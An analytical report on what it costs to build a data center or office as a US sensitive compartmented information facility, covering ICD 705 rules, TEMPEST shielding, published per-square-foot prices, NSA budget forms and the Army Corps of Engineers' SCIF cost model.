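# What It Costs to Build a Data Center as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility

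## What a SCIF is and what counts as its extra cost

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, suite or whole building that a US government official has approved for work with sensitive compartmented information (SCI). SCI is classified material that comes from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and its holders must keep it inside control systems that the Director of National Intelligence sets up. Most SCIFs look like ordinary offices, command centers or communications rooms with heavier doors. If a data center's computers will store or process SCI, at least part of the data center must be a SCIF. This includes a hall of GPUs running an AI model over intelligence reports.

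Meeting these rules makes a building more expensive. How much more depends partly on which measures an official requires at the site, and partly on what one divides the extra cost by.

### The rules and who applies them

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, laid down the basic rule in Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705. Under the directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), nobody may process, store, use or discuss SCI outside an accredited SCIF, and all SCIFs must meet the same physical and technical requirements. The rule concerns SCI only. The military's design criteria, the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities Planning, Design, and Construction* (2013), include a reminder that Secret and even Top Secret material does not necessarily need a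 SCIF. (The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) has since replaced that edition. A SAPF is the equivalent facility for a "special access program", such as a secret aircraft.)

The head of each intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs and may delegate that power to one named person, the accrediting official. The power to grant waivers is separate, and the accrediting official is not allowed to hold it. An agency needs a waiver to exceed the uniform requirements as well as to fall short of them, which somewhat limits unnecessary extras. Because the requirements are uniform, agencies accept one another's SCIFs, and any SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available for the others to use.

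ICD 705 is a few pages long and lacks the detail a builder needs to price a wall. That detail is in a technical specification two levels below the directive. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) lists the two standards that ODNI issued under the directive on September 17, 2010. ICS 705-1 covers physical and technical security, and ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and shared use. In *ICS 705-1*, ODNI ordered the technical specification and told its staff to keep it up to date. The specification first appeared in May 2011. Version 1.5.1 is *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the ODNI center that manages these rules. Contractors who talk about "building to ICD 705" usually mean this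 specification.

### Whether the rules changed in 2025 or 2026

*Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in Area Development, a magazine on choosing business sites, reports a 2025 update to ICD 705 by ODNI, the first since 2010, with more on radio-frequency protection and on TEMPEST, the control of stray signals from electronic equipment that could reveal the data inside it. By October 2025, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight, were telling landlords in *Leasing SCIF Space* that ODNI had overhauled the directive earlier that year, that SCIFs now had to have radio-frequency shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing ones would need a complete rebuild.

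Later sources do not support that. According to Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum in January 2025 requiring all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The memorandum set a deadline for existing SCIFs, many of which had been operating under the rules of their last accreditation, but did not introduce new rules. A revised ICS 705-1 was still pending in March 2026. The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, record that Christopher Stolkey, an industry member, expected it in the first quarter. On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for the compliance plans that contractors had been using to work toward the 2028 deadline. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield (2026), reported this in about June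 and added that version 1.5.1 was still in force and a revision was coming.

Most likely, neither the directive nor the specification changed in substance between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, and the lawyers mistook a deadline and an announced revision for a finished revision. It is unclear whether the revision has come out since. In any case, TEMPEST predates 2025; the Department of Defense's 2013 criteria already had a section on countermeasures.

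The confusion matters for cost because shielding is a large expense that not every SCIF has to include. ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, which project teams fill in for the accrediting official, notes that the official *may* require TEMPEST countermeasures for any SCIF, on the advice of a certified TEMPEST specialist, so the decision is made for each site. Fisher's description of a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage therefore fits only some SCIFs.

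### Open storage, closed storage and continuous operation

ICS 705-1 has six classes of SCIF, three of which cover temporary use or rooms where nobody stores SCI. Navy engineers typically deal with the other three, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022).

In a *closed storage* SCIF, staff lock all SCI, including computer hard drives, in government-approved containers when they are not using it. In an *open storage* SCIF, they may leave it out. A *continuous operation* SCIF is staffed 24 hours a day, every day.

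A data hall would normally be open storage. The drives sit in racks, the machines process SCI at three in the morning as readily as at noon, and nobody is going to pull ten thousand drives each evening and put them in safes. If operators are present around the clock, the hall could count as continuous operation instead. The test there is people, not machines: a hall that runs all night with the lights off and nobody inside is still open storage. (This is an inference from the definitions, which have no entry for data halls.)

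The Defense Department also uses "open storage area" for a secure room that holds ordinary Secret or Top Secret material, which can confuse anyone comparing quotes. Such a room is not a SCIF, and Cofer and Rau warn that it follows different security procedures and a different approval process.

### What costs money, and why identical buildings differ

The money goes first into the perimeter, which designers treat as six-sided because the floor and ceiling need as much protection as the walls. All six sides have to resist intruders and muffle speech. Doors need special locks, hinges and seals. Windows need protection, though it is better to have none. Every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the perimeter needs sealing, and some ducts need bars and an inspection hatch. The builder also installs intrusion sensors, control units and access readers inside, along with any protected cable routes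 to other secure areas. If the TEMPEST specialist asks for it, the builder separates classified from unclassified wiring, puts non-conducting breaks in metal pipes, filters the power lines or shields the room. Some of the money goes to security during construction rather than to the finished building: a site security manager, restrictions on who may do the work, fences, guards and escorts, X-ray machines, locked storage for materials, and technicians who watch the construction crew.

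No project gets all of this, and two identical buildings may get quite different parts of it. One reason is *security in depth*, the layers of protection around a SCIF that raise the odds of catching an intruder before they reach the information. ODNI's checklist gives four basic options: a military base or similar compound with its own American response force, a building with controlled entrances and elevators, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a fenced compound with controlled gates. A project abroad must have at least one of these, while a project in the United States may have none, though the accrediting official takes the layers into account.

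Suppose two companies build identical halls, one on an Army base and the other sharing a wall with a tenant that employs foreign nationals. The checklist covers the second situation in detail, including whether a foreigner could touch the SCIF's perimeter. The first hall might pass with the minimum wall, but the official could well ask for a stronger wall around the second, and perhaps shielding, even though the computers inside are the same.

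The other reason is the site risk assessment. The accrediting official is supposed to weigh threats against vulnerabilities and add protection until the risk is acceptable, and to do so "within acceptable cost", in the Department of Defense's phrase. The TEMPEST specialist makes a similar judgment based on the location, the volume and sensitivity of the information, how quickly it goes out of date, who controls the surroundings, and how strongly the equipment radiates. Cofer and Rau list cost among the factors, and in a footnote they tell the Navy's designers to make sure the officials understand what their requirements will cost, presumably because some don't. Military construction budgets are fixed three years before work starts, so any measure the official adds late comes after the budget is set.

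Industry complains that much of this weighing doesn't happen. According to a commentary from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, agencies that don't take the risk-managed approach pay for enhancements that no proper assessment supports. At a meeting in late 2024, Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman raised the lack of a government-wide policy for implementing ICD 705 and TEMPEST (NISPPAC, 2024). In 2026 Stolkey warned more specifically that a TEMPEST risk tool the government was developing tended to rate every scenario "high risk", which would push companies into needless retrofits. These complaints come from people who pay for SCIFs or speak for those who do, so they deserve some skepticism. But a tool that behaved as Stolkey described would raise the cost of the cheaper of the two halls above to that of the other.

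### The premium and its denominators

The *premium* is the cost of a building built as a SCIF minus the cost of the same building, on the same site, without the SCIF requirements:

premium = cost as a SCIF − cost of the baseline

The baseline is the building the owner would otherwise have built, with the same floor area, power, cooling, and construction date. The extra cost of a SCIF excludes anything that building would also have had, such as an Army base's existing fence, backup generators, or the hardening against a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse that some military sites need for reasons unrelated to SCI. It also excludes a commercial data center's cameras and badge readers, unless the SCIF rules require better ones. If the owner would have built a secure room for Secret data anyway, that room is the baseline and the extra cost is smaller.

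The same dollar premium can be stated in several ways. The first row below is an invented data center of 100,000 gross square feet, including 40,000 of SCIF, that supplies 20 megawatts to its computers. It would cost $200 million as an ordinary building, and the SCIF requirements add $12 million. The second row is the same shell with twice the power, assuming for simplicity that the baseline cost doubles and the security measures don't change. The third is an office building of 10,000 gross square feet with a 4,000-square-foot SCIF.

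| Invented building | Baseline | Premium | Per sq ft of SCIF | Per gross sq ft | Per megawatt | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, 20 MW | $200 million | $12 million | $300 | $120 | $600,000 | 6% |
| Same shell, 40 MW | $400 million | $12 million | $300 | $120 | $300,000 | 3% |
| Office | $3 million | $1.2 million | $300 | $120 | – | 40% |

The SCIF premium per square foot is the same for all three buildings. As a share of the baseline, it ranges from 3% to 40%, almost entirely because of differences in the cost of power and cooling, which are unrelated to security. Applying the office's 40% to the first data center would give a premium of $80 million instead of $12 million. A quoted price for finished space includes the baseline as well as the premium. The office would cost $420 per gross square foot in total, of which $120 is the premium.

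Cost figures also differ in what they include. Construction costs cover walls, doors, alarms, filters, and the labor to install them. Security staffing during construction is also part of the premium, because the baseline project would not need it, but it is often paid from another account. According to Cofer and Rau, the command that will use a Navy facility may pay for construction surveillance out of operating funds or, with approval, out of the construction budget. ODNI's checklist has separate questions on the cost estimate and funding source for security personnel, and a rule that surveillance technicians must not work under the general contractor. A contractor's bid can therefore leave out their cost entirely. Many projects within the United States have no such technicians, since ODNI requires them there only when the accrediting official says so.

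Equipment bought from other budgets, such as servers, is not a construction cost, but it can affect that cost. The TEMPEST specialist considers how strongly the equipment radiates, so an agency might buy machines that radiate less and need fewer TEMPEST measures in the building. Construction would then cost less and equipment more.

The premium also excludes the cost of delay, which can be comparable in size. A SCIF cannot operate until it is accredited. Stolkey and Stolley and colleagues both put accreditation at 12 to 18 months, while Cushman & Wakefield give 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. These ranges are compatible if much of the accreditation work happens during construction, as Cofer and Rau say it should. Delay adds cost only after the date the building would otherwise have opened. If the finished 20-megawatt hall sat empty for six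 months, at an 8% annual cost of capital, its owner would lose about $8.5 million, or about 70% of the premium, not counting the cost of any idle GPUs already bought.

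## Where published prices per square foot come from

The most commonly cited price for a SCIF is $350 to $1,000 per square foot. No published dataset supports this range, and it is unclear whether it refers to the total cost or a premium. Some builders publish their own prices, which are more informative, but these builders have a commercial interest in selling SCIFs. Military budget requests are better documented, but they cover very large buildings whose high cost is only partly due to SCIF requirements.

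### The $350 to $1,000 range

The earliest known appearance of the range is in the early 2025 Area Development article that announced an update to ICD 705. The article gives it in one sentence: the cost per square foot "can average anywhere between $350 and $1,000". The writer names no survey, sample or source, and it is unclear what "average" means when applied to a range. The same passage counts data centers as SCIFs and describes SCIFs as ranging from the size of a shipping container to an entire building, so the range has to cover nearly every kind of facility.

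The range may come from JLL, a commercial property firm that advises government contractors. In December 2025 JLL published a guide called *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction: Compliance, Security & Strategy*, and the magazine article has the same title up to the colon. If JLL's staff also wrote the article, the range could be their impression of projects they had handled. Nothing confirms this, and such an impression would be some evidence for the range, but weaker evidence than a dataset.

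A dataset of prices would be hard to put together. The government classifies the number and locations of SCIFs, according to *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, an article in the property trade publication Bisnow. Anna Shaffer of JLL told Bisnow that landlords and tenants typically leave the word "SCIF" out of their leases. Construction firms know what they charged but have little reason to tell competitors. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* mentions more than 100 SCIFs and nearly 1.7 million square feet of classified space since 1998 but gives no prices.

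Meanwhile, the range has spread. Pulse's *SCIF buildout integrator market in 2027* describes a year that has not yet begun, and comes from a web library that also reviews consumer products such as footrests. It says costs "have ballooned to" $350 to $1,000 but gives no earlier figure. It also says accreditation takes up to 36 months. Area Development had given 36 months as the top of a forecast, warning that accreditation times could double under the new rules. Pulse probably took both the cost range and the 36 months from the magazine, directly or at second hand, with the forecast restated as fact.

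In a similar case in April 2005, Michael Creaney, chief operating officer of a Baltimore contractor, told the Associated Press (2005) that even the most basic drywall SCIF cost double the $30 to $35 per square foot of conventional office space. He said the highest-security kind, in effect a SCIF inside a SCIF, could cost $300. Four years later, Security Today's *For Your Eyes Only* (2009) reported that an unnamed contractor had "recently" given a price of $60 to $70 for the most basic facility, about double conventional office space, and up to $300 for the highest security. These are Creaney's figures, with $30 to $35 doubled to $60 to $70, so anyone budgeting from them in 2009 was almost certainly using 2005 prices.

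Creaney's quote is old, but unlike the modern range, it includes a baseline. The basic SCIF added $30 to $35 per square foot, a 100% premium over that baseline.

### What such a price leaves unsaid

The low end of the modern range, $350 per square foot, could be either the full cost of a finished SCIF or the premium over ordinary office space. JLL surveys the cost of fitting out ordinary offices in 50 cities in the United States and Canada. MBA NewsLink's *Geopolitical Headwinds, Labor Constraints Reshape Office Fit-Out Costs, JLL Reports* gives the 2026 average for medium-quality space as close to $300 per square foot, and CoStar's *Tariffs, war with Iran drive up cost of office upgrades* gives it as about $295. If $350 is the full cost, the premium over the $295 average is $55, or 19%. If $350 is the premium, the finished SCIF costs $645. Full cost is the more natural reading, and if it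 is correct, a planner who adds $350 to a budget that already includes the office will overestimate the cost by about $295 per square foot.

The range also combines prices for new buildings and fit-outs. Unlike the owner of a new building, a tenant who turns part of an existing floor into a SCIF does not pay for the foundations, structure or roof, and may not pay for the main power and cooling, because the landlord has already bought them. It is also unclear whether the price includes radio-frequency shielding, alarms, furniture or computers.

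Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost at around $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. The firm, which sells accounting and consulting services to contractors, does not define "larger" or give a source. Another recent figure, from Bisnow, puts construction costs "frequently" above $500 per square foot, also without a source.

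### Builders' prices

The most detailed public prices come from *Top factors and applications that increase the price of building a SCIF*, last updated in 2024 by Adamo Security, a SCIF builder. For a SCIF under 200 square feet, Adamo recommends budgeting at least $900 per square foot and reports seeing $1,800. At 8,000 square feet, the cost can fall below $300 per square foot. Fit-outs of existing buildings typically cost $600 to $750 per square foot.

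Prices also depend heavily on the year. During the shortages after the pandemic, Adamo Security recommended a minimum of $1,500 per square foot for the smallest SCIFs and saw about $400 for large ones. An undated quote from that time could be two-thirds too high for 2024.

Small SCIFs cost more per square foot because some items do not shrink with the room. Every SCIF needs a design, a project manager, security oversight, an alarm system, an access control system and a sound-rated door with high-security hardware. Adamo's two extremes give a rough idea of how much these items add up to. Suppose a SCIF costs a fixed sum plus a constant amount per square foot, and take the extremes as exact: $180,000 for 200 square feet and $2.4 million for 8,000. The fixed sum is then about $123,000, and each square foot adds about $285:

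cost per square foot = $285 + $123,000 ÷ floor area

By this formula, a SCIF of 1,900 square feet costs about $350 per square foot, and one of 170 square feet costs about $1,000. Differences in size alone could therefore explain the whole published range, even if every SCIF had the same walls and alarms.

The formula can't support much more than that. It comes from two rough figures, a recommended minimum and a price that large projects may come in under. It also fits poorly with Adamo's own average of $600 to $750 per square foot for fit-outs, because it gives those prices only for rooms of roughly 260 to 390 square feet. Perhaps most of the company's jobs are that small, or perhaps a typical job includes things the cheap 8,000-square-foot one does not, such as shielding or new cooling.

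The $300 figure looks odd too. It is about what JLL reports for an ordinary office two years later, which would mean a large SCIF carries almost no premium. Adamo is probably pricing a project that can use the building's existing mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, one of the conditions it attaches to its prices. JLL's average may include more work on those systems. Subtracting one published price from another is therefore risky, even when both are for "fit-out".

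These statements come from sellers, who don't entirely agree. Strategic Solutions Unlimited's *The Cost to Build a SCIF or SAPF* says that fitting out an existing building is usually cheapest, followed by conventional new construction, modular units, and then containers. Adamo also prefers fit-outs, but for new construction it usually finds roll-on modular units (similar to a well-built mobile home) cheapest and panelized modular rooms most expensive. Strategic Solutions Unlimited sells modular and container SCIFs, so its admission that they cost more is believable. Both firms also advise readers to hire an expert, and warnings about expensive mistakes make that advice more persuasive.

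### The Defense Department's pricing guide

Military planners need a price for an ordinary building long before anyone has designed it, and they get one from the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026). The department's *UFC 3-730-01* (2011) explains that the armed services use the guide to prepare DD Form 1391, on which they itemize a construction project for Congress.

The guide's prices come from real contract awards, which the agents who manage military construction enter into a shared database. For each type of building, cost engineers collect the awards for new construction in the United States since September 2022. They need at least three awards and may look back a fourth year to find them. They adjust each award for location, using the national average as the baseline, for the number of bidders, and for the building's size relative to others in its group. They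 also convert it to October 2025 prices using an index that averages three commercial construction indices. Then they remove outliers and take the mean.

This is much better evidence than anything in the trade press, but three contracts are a small sample. The guide also uses award prices, which leave out cost growth after the job starts.

The price of a building includes conduits, racks and trays for an intrusion detection system, but not the system's installation. It also excludes the rough-in for electronic security (preparatory work that electricians do before the walls are closed), cybersecurity, and any antiterrorism measures beyond the military minimum. An estimator has to add these separately, but not all of them belong in a SCIF premium, since an ordinary military office may need some of them too. The price also excludes items unrelated to security: roads and utilities outside the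 building, contingency funds, government supervision, and equipment that other budgets pay for.

For SCIFs, the most useful price is the one for an administrative building. It serves as the baseline in the SCIF cost model that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ECB 2012-29* (2012) contains. The guide's text has no prices in it, for offices or anything else. The department puts them in a separate spreadsheet, and an estimator adjusts the one they need for the project:

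local price = guide price × location factor × size factor × escalation to the midpoint of construction

The size factor lowers the price per square foot of a large building. The Department of Defense's *UFC 3-701-06*, an older edition, explains that larger projects get quantity discounts and have more square feet over which to spread general overhead and the cost of moving crews and machines to and from the site.

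The Department of Defense issued two editions of its pricing guide in 2026, so "the 2026 guide" could be either. The February edition has October 2024 prices. The June edition has October 2025 prices and is meant for budgets from fiscal year 2029 onward. What the prices cover has also changed. In its August 2021 revision, the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2018) included protection against progressive collapse, in which one local failure brings down much of a building, only in the prices of certain medical buildings. The 2026 editions include it for any building with three or more floors, so a newer office price covers protection that an older one did not.

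### Two office buildings at Fort Meade

A DD Form 1391 starts with the primary facilities. The planner multiplies each building's floor area by a unit cost, then adds lump sums for items such as antiterrorism measures. Supporting facilities such as roads and power lines come next, followed by allowances for contingency, supervision and sometimes design. The form lists equipment funded from other budgets at the bottom, outside the total. The military uses the same form for data centers.

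The National Security Agency has published these forms for two large office buildings at its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. The form for East Campus Building 4 is in the agency's *FY 2022 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2021), and the form for Building 5 is in its *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025). The agency requires the whole of each building to meet SCIF standards.

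| Line on the form | Building 4, FY2022 | Building 5, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 857,335 sq ft | 760,000 sq ft |
| Unit cost | $573.17 per sq ft | $751.11 per sq ft |
| Building | $491.4 million | $570.8 million |
| Parking garage | $114.7 million | $112.6 million |
| Antiterrorism measures | $16.1 million | $27.9 million |
| Special costs | $15.4 million | $10.0 million |
| Total request | $802.0 million | $885.0 million |
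| Equipment from other budgets | $200.7 million | $193.5 million |

This form gives at least three possible prices per square foot for Building 4. The unit cost is $573. Dividing the whole request by the building's floor area gives $935, and adding the equipment gives $1,170. All three are total costs rather than premiums, and the two higher figures include the cost of a garage with more floor space than the building.

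The $885 million figure for Building 5 is out of date. The same form includes an $80 million "cost variation" from October 2024, which raises the authorized total by 9%, to $965 million. The agency does not explain the increase or divide it among the lines above. Spread evenly, it would bring the unit cost to about $819.

Much of the special costs line, the easiest to mistake for the SCIF premium, must be the price of doing any construction at National Security Agency headquarters, even an ordinary office. The agency attributes these costs to working on a secure site, including clearances for personnel and labor time lost to escort requirements. They add 2.3% to the rest of Building 4's estimated contract cost and 1.3% to Building 5's. They also add 2.0% to the estimate for a plan to widen Venona Road, which is on the same campus and in the same FY2026 request.

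The actual SCIF costs are spread across the form. The unit cost includes the sound-rated partitions. The agency describes intrusion detection along with its antiterrorism measures, so the antiterrorism line may include at least some of that cost. The roughly $200 million of equipment includes furniture, security systems, IT and other items, and the agency gives no separate figure for security.

Comparing these buildings with the guide's office price requires the adjustments described above. Location makes little difference, since the forms list construction costs around Fort Meade at 97% or 98% of the national average. Size should matter more, because few offices are this big, and a lower price per square foot for a large ordinary office would widen the gap. For the date adjustment, the midpoint of construction is August 2024 for Building 4 and September 2026 for Building 5. Neither the forms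 nor the guide's text includes the price of an ordinary office, so the size of the gap can't be calculated from them.

Whatever its size, the gap would reflect other differences besides the SCIF premium. The agency classes both buildings as command and intelligence facilities rather than administrative offices. They have equipment and communications rooms, raised floors, full basements, redundant power feeds and uninterruptible power supplies, most of which an ordinary office doesn't need. These features make the gap too large, though leaving out security equipment funded from other budgets reduces it. The unit costs are also planners' estimates, while the guide's come from signed contracts.

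The National Security Agency's FY2022 request also includes a new records center at Fort Meade, with 57,709 square feet of office space priced at $560.58 per square foot. This space has the same category code as the ordinary administrative building in the Army Corps' model, but it must meet SCIF standards. The records center is closer to an ordinary office than Building 4 is, so the guide's office price would be a fairer baseline for it, though the project still includes backup power for critical systems.

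A SCIF's purpose can also account for much of its price. The records center's humidity-controlled storage area costs $1,201.51 per square foot, more than twice as much as its offices, although both must meet the same SCIF standards. The storage area costs more because it has a 30-foot ceiling, a cold room, extremely flat floors and fixed shelving with built-in fire suppression. The builders' rule about size also doesn't hold well at this scale. Building 4 is about fifteen times as large as the records offices but costs slightly more per square foot, presumably because it has more equipment space.

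The unit cost rose by 31% between the two East Campus buildings, but stricter security shouldn't be assumed to be the cause. The unit cost of the parking garages, which are not SCIFs, rose by 15% over the same period, from $96.36 to $110.75 per square foot. If Building 4's price had risen at the same rate, it would have reached about $659, which is $92 less than Building 5's. Tighter SCIF requirements, costlier electrical equipment or a different layout could account for some of that difference. The Building 5 figure may also be a better estimate, because the agency finished designing the building in March 2024, more than a year before it published the $751 figure. Building 4's design was only 15% complete in January 2021, four months before the agency published the $573 figure, and was scheduled to be finished that April.

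## The Army Corps of Engineers' cost model

The Fort Meade forms mix the SCIF premium with other costs. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (Engineering and Construction Bulletin 2012-29, October 2012) gives a way to estimate the premium directly, as a multiple of the price of an ordinary office. It appears to be the only public government model that does this.

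The bulletin filled a gap in the Army's prices. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Appendix A, Part I and II (Building and Support Facilities)* (2012), a price list from that March, prices a 3,000-square-foot SCIF at $236 per square foot, but according to a note beside the entry, this excludes the countermeasures that ICD 705 requires. The list's general-purpose office would cost roughly the same, at about $256 per square foot for a building of that size.

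The Corps intended the model for "programming level" estimates, the rough figures that planners put on a DD Form 1391 before anyone has designed the building. The Corps told planners to make a detailed estimate later, once the project had a construction security plan and the accrediting official had given input.

### Five choices and two sums

A planner makes five choices about the SCIF. Each choice has one factor for construction and another for security labor. For a site in the United States, the factors are:

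| Choice | Option | Construction | Security labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF area | Up to 5,000 sq ft | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | 50,000 sq ft or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Threat | Category I: critical or high threat, or a highly vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |
| | Category II: high threat, building of low vulnerability | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Category III: low or medium threat | 0 | 0.50 |
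| Shielding | Required | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| | Not required | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| Labor pool | United States | 0.10 | 0 |

The planner adds up each column and multiplies both sums by the price per square foot of a general-purpose administrative building:

construction addition = office price × sum of construction factors

security addition = office price × sum of security factors

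The office price must match the SCIF's location and size, and the planner escalates it to the midpoint of construction. Together, the two results give the premium per square foot of SCIF. In the United States, this premium ranges from 1.5 times the office price for a large, unshielded SCIF under low threat to 3.2 times for a small, shielded one under high threat.

The threat category affects only security labor, by setting the share of the work that a surveillance team watches, which is 25% in Category I, 12.5% in Category II and 9% in Category III. The 0.30 for a SCIF without shielding is mainly for soundproofing, which the Corps notes every SCIF needs. Radio-frequency shielding, a conductive enclosure around the space, adds 0.70 to the construction sum, more than any other choice. The labor-pool factor for construction is effectively a fixed allowance, because it is 0.10 everywhere, including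 abroad.

### The Corps' example

The example is a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters with a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The site has average US costs, the threat is Category III, and the SCIF does not need shielding. The construction factors are 0.40 for size, 0.30 for soundproofing and 0.10 for labor, for a total of 0.80. The security factors are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, for a total of 0.90.

The Corps uses an office price of $252.40 per square foot, so construction adds $201.92 and security administration adds $227.16, for a total of $429.08 per square foot of SCIF. After rounding, the planner enters $1,515,000 for construction and $1,702,500 for security.

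On the DD Form 1391, "Enhanced SCIF Construction Cost" appears under the building, while "SCIF Security Administration Cost" has a new line further down, below government supervision, because the Corps expected a separate contract for it. The security administration line holds more than half of the premium, so anyone who looks only at the building's lines will miss it.

The headquarters costs $6,987,400 without these additions, so the SCIF raises the price of the building by 46%. This is less than the factors' total of 170% because they apply only to the SCIF's floor area and to the price of an office.

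The bulletin doesn't explain where $252.40 comes from. The March 2012 price list puts a 65,000-square-foot general-purpose office at $201 per square foot, in prices projected to October 2014. The size table in the Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) would raise that to about $253 for a 7,500-square-foot building. The Corps almost certainly made the same adjustment with an earlier table.

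This counts size twice, once in the office price and again in the SCIF factors. That may not be justified, because the SCIF is one part of a much larger building and the contractor has already brought its crews and machines to the site. Using the price of an office as large as the whole headquarters, about $210 per square foot, would lower the premium from $429 to about $358.

The building price may also involve some double counting. The price list labels the standard brigade headquarters "w/SCIF", and its prices come mostly from contracts awarded between 2009 and 2011. Some of those buildings probably had SCIFs built to the older rules, with soundproof walls already included in the price. The Corps then adds the full factors to that price.

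A second example puts the same SCIF in a friendly foreign country. The construction addition rises only to $252.40, but the security addition rises to $530.04 because American security staff have to be on site. In its first SCIF criteria, issued four months after the bulletin, the Department of Defense also expected the new rules to have significant cost impacts on SCIFs overseas, mainly because of restrictions on who could design and build them. It didn't mention a comparable impact at home, although in the Corps' model a SCIF in Kansas could cost 170% more than an office. The two documents aren't directly comparable, because the department was describing a change in the rules, while the Corps was pricing a SCIF against an office.

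### A SCIF above 50,000 square feet

For a large US site in the lowest threat category, the construction factors without shielding are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.70 in total. The security factors are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, or 0.80 in total. With shielding, the totals are 1.40 for construction and 0.90 for security. A 65,000-square-foot SCIF is convenient for converting these factors to dollars because the $201 office price needs no size adjustment.

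| SCIF, Category III, 2014 prices | Office price | Construction | Security | Premium per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 sq ft, unshielded | $252.40 | $201.92 | $227.16 | $429.08 |
| 65,000 sq ft, unshielded | $201.00 | $140.70 | $160.80 | $301.50 |
| 65,000 sq ft, shielded | $201.00 | $281.40 | $180.90 | $462.30 |

The premium for the 65,000-square-foot SCIF is $19.6 million without shielding and $30.0 million with it. Shielding doubles the added construction cost but raises the total premium by only about half, because security labor costs barely change.

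Most of the saving per square foot between the two unshielded SCIFs comes from the office price, which falls by 20%. The sum of the SCIF factors falls by 12%.

Getting the shielding choice wrong is expensive even on a small project. Both options on the worksheet begin with the words "TEMPEST assessment is complete", and there is no option for a planner who doesn't know yet. Suppose the planner of the brigade headquarters left shielding out and the TEMPEST specialist later asked for it. The extra factors, 0.70 for construction and 0.10 for security, would add about $1.5 million, or 15% of the $10.2 million for the building and its SCIF. That happens to be an awkward number. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Roles and Responsibilities for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) Planning and Design* (2015), the Army could approve an overrun of up to 15% itself, but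 a larger one had to wait for Congress. (The limit applies to the whole project, which also includes things like roads and utilities, so shielding alone would probably stay below it.)

### Why a data-center price is the wrong baseline

The Corps applies its factors to an office price, even when the SCIF is in another kind of building. In its example, the headquarters costs $161 per square foot, but the Corps multiplies the office price of $252.40 by the factors.

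Using the price of the host building instead would give a meaningless result for a data center. The hypothetical 20-megawatt data center described earlier costs $2,000 per gross square foot, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives a construction addition of $1,400 per square foot. The addition would double to $2,800 for the version with twice the power, even though the security measures are the same. The error is smaller but still serious for the computer buildings on the Army's 2012 list. A 21,000-square-foot "information processing center" cost $328 per square foot, compared with about $230 for an office of that size, so using the center's own price would inflate the premium by more than 40%.

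Even with the right baseline, the model is of little use for very large buildings. Its size scale stops at 50,000 square feet, so a SCIF of 60,000 square feet has the same factors as one of 600,000. The office price per square foot falls as the building grows, but the discount in the Department of Defense's size table stops at 8%, for a building about three times the standard size. Beyond that, the estimated premium grows in direct proportion to floor area. The Corps gives no evidence that real SCIF costs grow this way.

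### How far to trust the factors

The model's office price is based on contract awards. The Corps published no such data for the factors, which look like planners' judgments and are all multiples of 0.10. Going from Category I to Category II cuts the share of work that the surveillance team watches from 25% to 12.5% and lowers the security factor by 0.20. Going from Category II to Category III cuts that share by only 3.5 percentage points, but lowers the factor by another 0.20.

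The estimated premium also drops abruptly between size bands. In Category III without shielding, it is 2.0 times the office price just below 5,000 square feet and 1.7 times just above, so a planner could cut the estimated premium by about 15% by adding one square foot to a SCIF. At 50,000 square feet, the drop is about 12%. These drops matter little for a first budget, but they make the model unsuitable for deciding how large a SCIF should be.

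The model's treatment of surveillance is a bigger problem for US sites. The lowest threat category still includes a security factor of 0.50, although many projects in the United States have no surveillance technicians. If that factor mainly covers the cost of those technicians, a planner could subtract up to $126 per square foot, or nearly $950,000 in total, from the Corps' example.

Updating the model is also harder than it looks. The Department of Defense's 2026 guidance on programming estimates uses a price of $503 per square foot for a 45,000-square-foot office in a worked example, apparently at October 2021 prices. At 65,000 square feet that comes to about $485, or 2.4 times the Army's price for 2014. The model would raise the SCIF premium by the same proportion:

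| 65,000 sq ft SCIF, Category III, 2021 prices | Construction | Security | Premium per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | $340 | $388 | $728 |
| Shielded | $680 | $437 | $1,116 |

There is no good reason to think that SCIF costs rose this much. The hourly cost of an escort and the price of a steel door do not necessarily rise with the price of a whole office building, which also depends on energy rules, foundations and which contracts are in the sample. The office price also covers different work now. The Army's 2012 price included installing an intrusion detection system, but the Department of Defense's June 2026 pricing guide excludes it, so anyone who applies the old factors to a new price has to add the installation back.

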